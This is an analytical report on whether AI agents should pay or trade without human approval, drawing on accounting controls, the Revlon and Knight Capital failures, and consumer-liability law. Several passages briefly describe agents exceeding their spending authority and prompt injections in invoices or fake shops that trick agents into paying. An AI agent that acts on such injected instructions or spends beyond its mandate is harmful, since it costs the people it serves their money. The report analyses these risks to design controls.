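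Segregation of duties is an accounting control that prevents any single person or system from both starting and approving a payment. A clerk who could both add suppliers and release payments could invent a supplier and pay himself. If a colleague has to release the payment, the fraud succeeds only if she colludes or fails to check it properly.

Approval of the order protects a company more than the later approvals do. If the company orders $48,000 of valves, it owes the money once they arrive, and a manager who refuses to approve the invoice only delays the payment. An agent that can place orders can therefore create debts even if a person still has to release every payment.

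### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 makes a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify its quarterly and annual reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. Section 404 requires management to assess in each annual report whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also report on that assessment.

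Management needs a standard to assess the controls against. Most companies use the 2013 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint project of five US accounting and finance associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to AI, including agents.

Auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard set by their US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under it, they often trace a transaction such as the valve purchase from the first request to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the staff. They can test a control by asking employees how it works, watching them, inspecting the records or carrying out the control again themselves, but they can't rely on employees' answers without other evidence.

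If an auditor finds that one clerk can both add suppliers and release payments, she considers whether another control would catch a large false payment. If none would, the company may have a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts. This can be true even if nobody has stolen anything. A company with even one material weakness must tell investors that its controls are not effective. The disclosure may lower its share price and raise its audit fees and borrowing costs. Executives who knowingly certify a false report can face prosecution.

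These duties concern the accuracy of the accounts, so they apply only weakly to small purchases. Auditors often start by treating an error of about 5% of pre-tax profit as significant, which is $50 million for a company with $1 billion in pre-tax profit. An agent that wastes $4,000 is far below that level. But a thousand agents that can each spend $4,000 a month could together spend $48 million a year. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether several minor deficiencies together amount to a material weakness.

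### Whether the control has to be a person

Section 404 requires an "adequate" control structure and an honest assessment of it, but it does not require a person to approve payments. The PCAOB assumes in places that people carry out controls, since auditors must check that whoever performs a control has the authority and competence to do so. But it also regards automated controls as generally less risky than those that depend on an individual, provided the company manages its computer systems well. For example, a program that blocks payments above $10,000 applies that limit consistently.

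COSO describes generative AI as probabilistic and capable of being "confidently wrong", and advises companies to treat its output as claims that need evidence. But it asks for human checking only in proportion to the risk. In one of its examples, an agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry by itself if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy, and sends other entries to a person. A ledger entry is easier to reverse than a payment, so this example does not settle how much freedom an agent should have to send money.

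Human approval then applies to the threshold. COSO lists "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates too much, as a risk. It recommends that several people approve any change to the threshold and that staff check a sample of entries afterwards. In another COSO example, a wrong currency setting sent many transactions to staff for review and delayed the month-end accounts by two days. A manager facing that queue could be tempted to clear it quickly by loosening the threshold so that the agent posts more entries alone.

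Segregation of duties also has to cover whoever configures the agent. COSO recommends that the people who can change an AI system's settings be separate from those who approve or review its output. For example, a purchasing manager whose agent keeps reaching its spending limit should not be able to raise the limit alone.

Companies could try to keep these duties separate by using one agent to start payments and another to approve them. This gives little protection if both run on the same model, because a prompt injection in an invoice that fools the first agent may also fool the second. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models. An ordinary program that checks the payee and the amount, like the outside check Uchibeke tested, is even more independent.

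If a manager approves an AI system's matches after looking only at its output, COSO considers the company to be relying on the AI and to need evidence that it works. COSO accepts less evidence if she repeats the matching herself for some or all of the items and records it. Approval without this checking should therefore not reduce the evidence that the company's auditor expects.

### How three people approved the Revlon payment

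Payment approval can fail even when three people take part and the sum is very large, as it did at Citibank in August 2020. Citibank handled payments on a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). It sent them about $900 million, including the full principal of $894 million, which was not due for another three years.

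The Second Circuit's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) explains how this happened. One group of lenders was exchanging its share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay interest to all the lenders at the same time. In Citibank's software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. But the software sent payments to outsiders unless the user suppressed them.

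Citibank used what it called a "six-eye" procedure, in which a contractor in India entered the payment, his manager checked it and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. The team received the instruction to proceed at 4:54 p.m., and the money left about an hour later. The trial judge found that all three men thought one setting would keep the principal inside the bank, but the software's manual called for three settings.

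If two reviewers each catch 80% of mistakes independently, only 4% get past both, but if they share the same false belief about how the software works, the second reviewer catches almost none of the mistakes the first one missed. The size of the payment did not alert them either, because the correct transaction would also have shown the full principal moving, but to an internal account.

A simple automatic check might have done better than a fourth person. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so a program that compared that amount with the outgoing payment would have found a gap of $894 million.

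This is a single case, and it is famous because it went wrong. Insurance Journal cites an estimate that banks wire $5.4 trillion a day, and nobody counts the mistakes that reviewers stop, so the case shows how approval can fail but not how often. It is also weak evidence for letting agents act alone, because an agent working from the same mistaken instructions could have made the same error faster.

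Recovering the money took much longer than approving the payment. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) reports that managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other managers refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was close to collapse and its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the mistaken payment had spared their clients a large loss.

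The trial judge let the lenders keep the money in February 2021. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Loeb & Loeb (2022) explain that the judges thought the warning signs would have led "a reasonably prudent person" to ask whether the payment was an error. Citibank had by then gone two years without the $500 million. Payments by AI agents could cause similar disputes, and a small company may not survive that long without the money.

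### What approval costs in money and days

Companies rarely publish what approval alone costs them, so the figures in this example are invented. If three employees each spend two minutes on an invoice and their time costs $60 an hour, approval costs $6 per invoice, or $300,000 a year for a company with 50,000 invoices. If one invoice in a thousand is wrong and the employees catch 80% of the wrong ones, approval saves an average of 0.08% of the money paid, which is more than $6 on any invoice above $7,500.

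Delay can cost far more than staff time. Suppliers sometimes offer a 2% discount to customers that pay within ten days instead of thirty. On the $48,000 valve invoice, that discount is worth $960. If a manager does not approve the invoice until the eleventh day, the lost discount and staff time cost the company $966, while the approval saves it an average of $38. Late approval is no more worthwhile on a larger invoice, because the lost discount grows with the amount.

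These figures are a stronger argument for speeding up human approval than for removing it. Software could match the documents within minutes, remind the manager on the second day and pass the invoice to her deputy on the fourth. The company would still get the discount, and a person would still approve the payment. The commercial case for removing human approval is strongest where even a few minutes matter, such as buying extra computing power when a website suddenly becomes busy.

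### What finance chiefs would delegate

Finance chiefs seem more willing to take an agent's advice than to give it authority. In a PYMNTS survey, 52% said they would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity (the cash a company keeps available) or payment timing, but fewer than one in three would let AI reallocate budgets.

The 52% figure covers recommendations, which a person can still reject, so it does not show support for payments without approval. Reallocating a budget is closer to delegation, but it changes how much a department may spend and does not send money to anyone. The results suggest that finance chiefs are cautious about their main budgets, but give little evidence of whether they would let an agent buy a $50 software licence.

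PYMNTS also urges mid-sized companies to automate payment investigations, reconciliation and approvals before they let agents move money, and presents this as a way to save money without giving up control. But if software approves the invoices and a person only releases the payments, that person checks them after the company already owes the money. An employee who releases a batch of 300 payments is also less likely to know whether the company needed each purchase than someone who approves invoices individually.

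### Company cards for agents

Agents are entering corporate finance through purchases too small to need a manager's approval. Ramp, Mercury and other financial technology companies now issue company cards that agents can use to buy supplies, book travel and pay suppliers. Many companies let employees make small card purchases without asking first, so giving an agent a card may require no change to the approval policy.

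Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* describes how such a card works. The agent asks the card issuer for a card number and proposes a spending limit, permitted types of merchant and an expiry date. The issuer compares the request with the company's policy and creates the card. At each purchase, software checks the amount, the type of merchant, the region and how many purchases the agent has made recently. The software declines the purchase if any check fails. The company can cancel the card at any time.

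Since the agent proposes its own limit, the policy matters more than the limit on any one card. If the policy allows cards of up to $5,000, an agent could request $5,000 to buy something that costs $50. Merchant types are also a loose allowlist, because an agent with a card restricted to software companies could still pay thousands of sellers. Ramp says some issuers instead tie the card to a single transaction, which gives much tighter control.

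Ramp, which sells these cards, says they replace the sequence of purchase request, approval, purchase order, invoice and payment with a transaction the agent completes in seconds. This removes the segregation of duties between those steps, because the same agent chooses the supplier, places the order and pays. The only duties still separate from the agent's are setting its limits and later reconciling the card statement.

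Limits on individual purchases do not always keep a company's total commitments small. If a company requires a manager's approval for purchases above $1,000, an agent can sign up for software at $900 a month without approval, even though the subscription costs $10,800 a year. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, warns that ten individually permitted purchases could also leave a company dependent on one supplier or tied to overlapping contracts. It recommends extra checks for new suppliers, long contracts and unusual patterns, rather than having a person approve every purchase.

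Reconciliation may also catch less when software does it. Jamison (2026), in *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend*, observes that even a manager who rubber-stamps expenses will probably notice a Netflix subscription on a company card, while an AI reviewer will pass it unless told to consider the type of merchant. Jamison runs Extend, which sells software for controlling company spending, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. His example still illustrates how a careless human check can catch things nobody thought to write into a rule.

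### Listed and private companies

The legal pressure to maintain controls varies with the size of a company and where it gets its money.

| Type of US company | Management must assess controls each year | Auditor must report on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Larger listed company | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller listed company | Yes | No |
| Emerging growth company (broadly, a newly listed company below a revenue ceiling) | Yes | No |
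| Most private companies | No | No |

The two middle rows show exemptions that Congress added later. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* records complaints that Section 404 was too costly for small and medium-sized companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, changed its rules in December 2006. Congress exempted smaller listed companies from the auditor's report in 2010 and emerging growth companies in 2012. All of these companies still had to assess their controls.

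Private companies can follow COSO voluntarily, and KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes COSO's AI guidance as applicable to every kind of entity. Lenders or investors may also insist on similar controls. But a private company that gives an agent a card without effective limits doesn't have to report a material weakness.

Private companies might therefore delegate earlier, and they have practical reasons to. A company with two people in its finance team cannot easily assign six steps to six employees. The PCAOB accepts that even small listed companies may need alternatives to segregation of duties, such as closer review by senior managers. Mercury built its business largely on start-ups, which suggests that agent cards will reach young private companies early.

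This evidence is indirect, and no public survey seems to compare when listed and private companies first let agents pay without approval. Ramp and Mercury could make the comparison from their own records, which show which customers are listed and what limits those customers set. Owners of small companies also lose their own money on a bad payment, which gives them a reason to be careful that managers of large companies may lack.

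Larger listed companies still have a legal duty to maintain and test their internal controls. Smaller companies objected to the cost and won exemptions from part of that duty, while the current push to let agents pay without approval comes largely from firms that sell cards and software. When an agent makes a bad purchase within its limits, the company that gave it the card will usually bear the loss at first, so it has a stronger reason to keep effective limits than a shopping service has when someone else pays for its mistakes. But the law requires the controls to be reliable as a whole, so a company can stop requiring human approval for small payments without violating the law.

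## Securities trading after human approval of each order ended

Companies have mostly kept people in their payment process, but in stock markets competition removed human approval of individual orders years before AI agents existed. Regulators then made brokers put automated limits on how much their customers could trade. This history is evidence on whether competition erodes human approval and whether law can replace that approval with something better.

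### Why speed ended approval

An investor buys shares by sending an order to a broker, a firm licensed to trade on an exchange. When brokers took orders by phone, a person saw each one. Exchanges generally fill the best-priced order first and, if prices are equal, the one that arrived first, so a delay can cost money.

Suppose a customer orders 500 shares when 500 are on sale at $20.00 and the next ones cost $20.05. If the broker spends five seconds checking the order, a faster buyer may take the shares at $20.00, and the customer would then pay $25 more. If reversing a mistaken order costs $500 and the check catches 80% of mistakes, the check saves more than $25 per order on average only if more than one order in 16 is wrong.

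By 2010, orders came too fast for a person to approve each one. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule-making document *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes much of the order flow as automated and says algorithms could place more than 1,000 orders a second. A person who took five seconds over each order would need about 83 minutes to approve 1,000 orders.

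The share of trading that counts as automated depends heavily on the definition. For example, a fund manager may decide to sell a million shares and leave a program to split the sale into thousands of orders, without anyone approving each one.

Some brokers also stopped using software to check orders before they reached the exchange. Under this arrangement, called "naked" access, customers sent orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. Customers got faster trading and lower costs, and brokers could compete for more business. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. This fits the erosion argument closely, because customers who traded on speed had a clear reason to prefer the broker that checked least.

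### Automated limits before each order

The SEC ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have placed $720 million of orders. The SEC also pointed to 6 May 2010, when US markets fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered.

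Under the rule, a broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it looks erroneous or would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The thresholds apply to totals, so if a customer with a $5 million limit has already used $4.9 million, the system must refuse another $200,000 order, even if the order itself looks normal.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these controls, with a narrow exception for customers that are registered brokers. A hedge fund therefore cannot raise its own limit. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

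The SEC received 47 comment letters, and nearly all supported the rule's aim. The rule would apply equally to every broker, but it lets each one set its own thresholds, so a broker can comply with a limit too high to stop anything.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, had a serious failure a year after the rule took effect. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a software update. Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August 2012 and had written new code for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

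1. **The missed server.** In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on.
2. **The missing counter.** Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight moved the counter that told it when to stop in 2005 and never retested the function.
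3. **The unread e-mails.** From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Staff did not usually read messages of that type.
4. **The open.** Trading began at 9:30. The eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.
5. **The attempted repair.** Staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

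In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

Human approval of customers' orders would not have prevented the error, because all 212 orders were genuine and the router mishandled them afterwards. A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the error, but Knight did not have one.

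Knight had a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. Knight relied on people to watch a screen that gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

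The annual certification had also become a formality. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and did not notice that he should have certified that its controls did comply.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss was the greater deterrent. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades and the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones.

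### Cancelling every order at once

*Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's legally binding standards on algorithmic trading, also requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every market it uses. The European Securities and Markets Authority, ESMA (2017), considers this "kill functionality" essential in case an algorithm misbehaves. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order.

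The same standards apply in the UK, where the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to set out how they will test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially change it. Such testing should find faults like Knight's untested function. Exchanges must also have a kill function, and the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to use it if a member cannot delete its own orders or if erroneous duplicates appear.

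Cancellation cannot undo completed trades, and somebody has to decide to use it. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and each minute of hesitation cost millions. A limit that software enforces before each order requires no such decision.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup had both automated limits and human confirmation on 2 May 2022, but only some of the automated limits worked. A trader in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares. A price feed was down, so the one field the trader checked showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right.

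The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window. Only 18 were visible at a time, so reading them all required scrolling through 40 screens. Some warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest for soft blocks. The warning about the basket's total value contained no figure because of the missing price data. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A second window then showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, some 3,400 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

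| What happened to the basket | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm's system refused some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

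Automatic controls therefore stopped most of the basket, while two confirmations by a person stopped none of it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of UK banks, concluded in its *Final Notice* (2024) that traders could easily click through the warnings. The design of the window encouraged this nominal approval, because someone who has to dismiss hundreds of warnings in one click learns to treat them as a formality.

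The trader found the mistake eleven minutes after placing the order, when a separate risk screen showed a rapidly growing negative figure instead of the expected positive one of about $1.1 billion. The screen gave the trader new information, whereas the trader mostly used the warning window to confirm an existing belief. Of Citigroup's two monitoring teams, one did not act on 284 alerts about large orders, and the other sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

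The automated limits also had weaknesses. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. Such a block would have cancelled the entire order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for two years. Spending caps for shopping agents could likewise be raised and left unreviewed.

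Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. Within two weeks it had added the missing block and returned the price control to 5%.

### What AI agents may trade

Retail brokers are now extending this kind of automation to ordinary customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood has opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can tell an agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, or let it look for trades overnight. Customers can choose whether to confirm each trade.

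| Platform | Human approval | Main limit on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Optional for each trade | A separate account and a cap on trade size |
| Interactive Brokers | Optional for each order, for eligible clients | A separately funded part of the account |
| Public | The customer approves each agent before it starts | The customer's instructions |
| Coinbase | The customer sets limits in advance | A separate sub-account, with caps and permitted assets |

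Competition may already be pushing brokers to stop requiring human approval of each order. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* described Interactive Brokers as limiting AI to advice. On 21 October, Interactive Brokers announced that connected AI could submit orders without the client approving each one, and said this would help investors act on opportunities as they arise. The timing fits the claim that firms that hold back must follow their competitors, though the company had decades of experience with automated trading and may have planned the change long before.

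Use is growing, but the figures are uncertain. According to Roberts, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents by late September, and agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the count probably includes requests for data as well as trades. The US head of Moomoo, another broker that sells this service, said in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026.

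These products give agents two kinds of authority. Anderson (2026), in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets*, distinguishes an agent that buys a set number of shares at a set price from one that develops its own strategy. The first is an easier way to place an ordinary order, but the second has the discretion of a fund manager, which raises questions about who owes the customer a duty of care. Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice. The PYMNTS survey of finance chiefs suggests that company treasuries are more cautious than retail investors.

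Oversight after the fact can be very limited. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of markets regulators, classes a person as "on the loop" if an AI system acts unless that person objects. A customer who is notified after each trade has less control than that, because it is too late to object.

Finder's *What happens to your money* compares the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi and Coinbase and finds that all four put the risk of a bad trade on the customer. The US scheme that protects brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not losses from an agent's poor decisions. The financial limits in Rule 15c3-5 mainly protect brokers and markets, so an agent could lose all of a customer's $10,000 through small, valid orders that pass every check.

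### What the live-money tests found

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1 in 2025, tested how language models trade when nobody approves their orders. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each of six models received $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, using numerical market data and with "zero human intervention". The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the results.

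| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30% of the $60,000. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the loss of OpenAI's model at 63%.

Six accounts trading for 17 days provide far too little data to rank the models or measure their skill. DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at one point but finished with a profit of $489, so a different closing date could have changed the order. Nof1 held another season that ended in December. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that a newer version of Grok won it with an average gain of 12% over four competitions in two weeks. That result may reflect a better model or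 luck. All of these models are now out of date.

The contest is more useful as evidence about limits. Four models lost between 42% and 59% of their money while trading within the rules, and the main limit on their losses was the size of the account.

### Why limits on totals were possible

Replacing human approval with binding limits was practical in securities markets partly because orders reach a stock exchange through a licensed broker. The broker is legally responsible for everything traded under its identifier, even if a customer wrote the algorithm. Regulators can therefore supervise a manageable number of firms instead of every trader. An agent that pays from a self-held crypto wallet may have no such firm between it and the seller.

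Exchanges also keep central records. The SEC could count Knight's trades stock by stock. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, searches enormous volumes of market data for fraud and anomalies, its chief information officer told IT Brew (*How FINRA is using AI*). A broker that secretly dropped its checks would risk being caught the first time it made a large error.

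The limits are easy to automate because software can add up the value of a customer's orders almost instantly. Brokers also had money at stake. Knight bore nearly all the losses from its own failure, so careful brokers could see the value of the controls. Retail brokers whose terms pass an agent's losses to customers have less incentive to use them.

Limits on each customer may also fail to prevent many customers from selling the same share at once, a problem that agents could make worse. Robinhood's service offers a choice of three models at launch. If 100,000 agents built on the same model each sold $2,000 of a share on the same morning, they would sell $200 million in total without breaching any individual limit.

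Regulators have started to ask for human approval again in some cases. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for finance, now advises firms to define when an agent must seek approval, based on the task's risk. The guidance is not law. In the US, lawmakers had questioned the SEC about trading by agents by July 2026, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the US regulator FINRA has warned that agents can exceed their authority.

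Pressure from fast-trading customers and the brokers that competed for them ended human approval of each order in securities markets, without any notable repeal of rules. Knight and Citigroup bore most of the losses from their own errors, though their trades also disturbed prices for other investors. Later legal limits on trading totals seem to have held, but they work only as well as the thresholds that brokers choose and enforce. Retail customers now bear the losses from their agents' bad trades, and they set most of the caps that protect them.

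## When checking an agent's payments pays for itself

Retail customers who let an agent trade usually bear its losses, so they must decide which of its orders to check, as must anyone who lets an agent spend money. The test used earlier for the erosion argument also gives the smallest payment worth checking.

### The break-even payment

Suppose the person or firm that decides whether to check loses a share s of a payment of size V when the payment is bad. A check then prevents an average loss of d × p × s × V, where p is the chance that the payment is bad and d is the share of bad payments that the check catches. If the check costs c, it pays for itself when

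V > c / (d × p × s)

The right-hand side is the break-even payment. The table uses the earlier shopping example, in which a check takes 20 cents' worth of time and one payment in a hundred is bad.

| Decider | Share of the loss borne | Share of bad payments caught | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss | 100% | 80% | $25 |
| Bears a tenth of the loss | 10% | 80% | $250 |
| Bears the whole loss but has a weak checker | 100% | 50% | $40 |

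If the person deciding whether to check payments bears only a tenth of the loss from an error, the break-even payment is ten times larger than if they bear all of it. Using a checker who catches half the errors instead of 80% raises the break-even payment by only 60%. The two effects multiply, so for someone who bears a tenth of the loss and uses the less accurate checker, checking doesn't pay for itself on payments below $400.

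The loss from a wrong purchase may differ from its price. If a shopper can return a wrong purchase for a tenth of what she paid, she should check only purchases above $250. But she should also check a $20 trial that turns into a $240 subscription, even though $20 is below the threshold.

### Debit and credit cards in the United States

The law largely determines s, the share of the loss that each party bears. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. If a thief makes an unauthorised transfer, the customer's loss may be capped at $50, capped at $500 or unlimited, depending mainly on how quickly she reports the problem. Carelessness does not increase her share. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, says this is true even if she writes her PIN on her card.

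She can lose this protection by giving someone access to her account. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a person a card or code and the authority to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds it. Her liability for further transfers ends when she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized to make them. Suppose she gives an agent her bank login and tells it to spend no more than $50, but it spends $900. If the rule applies to agents, she is liable for the full $900, whereas a customer who lost a card with the PIN written on it might lose only $50.

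Lawyers disagree on whether it is settled that users are responsible for what an AI agent does with their credentials. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing from the US law firm Goodwin, treats a user who hands credentials to a third party, human or AI, as responsible for what follows. Klungness and colleagues consider the point unresolved, and the CFPB's examples of such third parties are a family member and a co-worker, not software.

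BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces the definition of an unauthorised transfer, which covers only transfers initiated by "a person other than the consumer". If a court regards the agent as the customer's tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If it regards the agent's developer as the other person, she gave that person access. She would probably bear the loss in both cases.

Fraud against the agent is harder to classify. Regulation E protects a customer when a thief obtains her card or code through fraud. If a prompt injection makes the agent reveal her debit card number, the thief's later transfers seem to be covered. Her claim is weaker if the injection makes the agent pay a fake shop, because the thief never had the card.

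Credit card customers may be better protected. Under Regulation Z, a cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* counts a transaction as unauthorised if someone used fraud to obtain the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. That wording could cover a payment that a fake shop tricked the agent into making. But the cardholder is liable when someone she trusted with the card exceeds his authority, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2012) also counts implied or apparent authority as authority.

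A consumer may also dispute the purchase itself if she did not accept the goods or they did not arrive as agreed, according to Goodwin. In the firm's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. One option is a claim against the card issuer over a dispute with the merchant, but the CFPB says this covers only the amount she still owes for the purchase when she first complains.

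### When the merchant pays

Card networks promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions, subject to conditions. According to Mondaq, the issuer normally refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant can prove that the customer authorised the payment. Merchants therefore have reason to want a person's approval on record, or to block agents altogether.

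Goodwin distinguishes two risks for merchants. The customer may say the agent exceeded its authority, or she may regret the purchase and claim there is a problem with the goods. A large merchant can make the agent platform accept the losses from these disputes by contract, but a small one usually can't. Merchants with many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their payment processor.

Goodwin thinks having users review the terms before each purchase would reduce these disputes most effectively but make the product less attractive. It instead recommends a pause for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods. Visa now requires agent platforms to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits she set and keep records. A platform that complies will probably avoid network fines, but a user can still sue it for exceeding her instructions. No statute settles that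 dispute, so the outcome depends on what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what the records show.

### Payments by companies

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in much the same form, governs wire transfers and companies' payment orders. A company and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a code that must accompany each order. Under the rule in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), an order then binds the company "whether or not authorized" if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith.

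Whether a procedure is reasonable depends partly on the size, type and frequency of the company's usual payments and on the procedures that similar companies use. A company can reduce its own protection by refusing the bank's offer of a reasonable procedure that includes a second person's approval and choosing one that its agent can complete alone. The law then deems the chosen procedure reasonable, provided the company agreed in a record to be bound by it.

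Under an exception in the Code of Virginia's *Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders*, the bank bears the loss if the company proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through the company's systems or information. The company's fault is irrelevant. An attack through the company's payment agent would rarely qualify, because the attacker would have used software that the company controls.

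Companies can better protect themselves by instructing their bank to enforce the limit. Suppose a manufacturer tells its bank, in writing and in good time, to refuse any order above $10,000 that lacks an employee's approval. If the bank still accepts an unapproved $80,000 order from the agent, it probably cannot hold the company to that order. A limit that exists only in the agent's settings does not give the company this protection.

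### Refunds in the UK and EU

UK banks must refund many customers who were tricked into sending money themselves. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the international law firm Freshfields, explains that the sending and receiving banks split the refund equally, up to £85,000. In the refund scheme's first ten months, victims got back 88% of the money they lost to scams it covered, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* (2025).

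The scheme does not clearly apply when the scammer deceives an agent instead of a person. In May 2026, Freshfields found no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds its customer's spending limit, and offered the scheme only as an analogy that regulators might follow. It warned that banks' total exposure could be large because agents can authorise many payments quickly, and suggested that banks share the risk with agent developers by contract.

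A refund duty can also produce too much checking, because the bank decides whether to ask but doesn't have to count the customer's time. Suppose a bank bears half of each loss and showing a prompt costs it 2 cents. By the earlier figures, it gains from asking about every payment above $5. If the customer's time is included, at 20 cents per prompt, asking benefits the bank and customer together only above $27.50. Customers who dislike the prompts may move to another bank, which would correct some of the excess.

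EU law also requires payment providers to refund unauthorised payments, although customers still bear part of card fraud losses. As in the UK, it's unclear whether a payment that an agent makes beyond its mandate counts as unauthorised.

| Payment | Who probably bears the loss if the agent exceeds its instructions | Who has the strongest reason to want approval |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or consumer bank transfer | Customer | Customer |
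| US credit card | Customer, or the merchant if she successfully disputes the goods | Customer and merchant |
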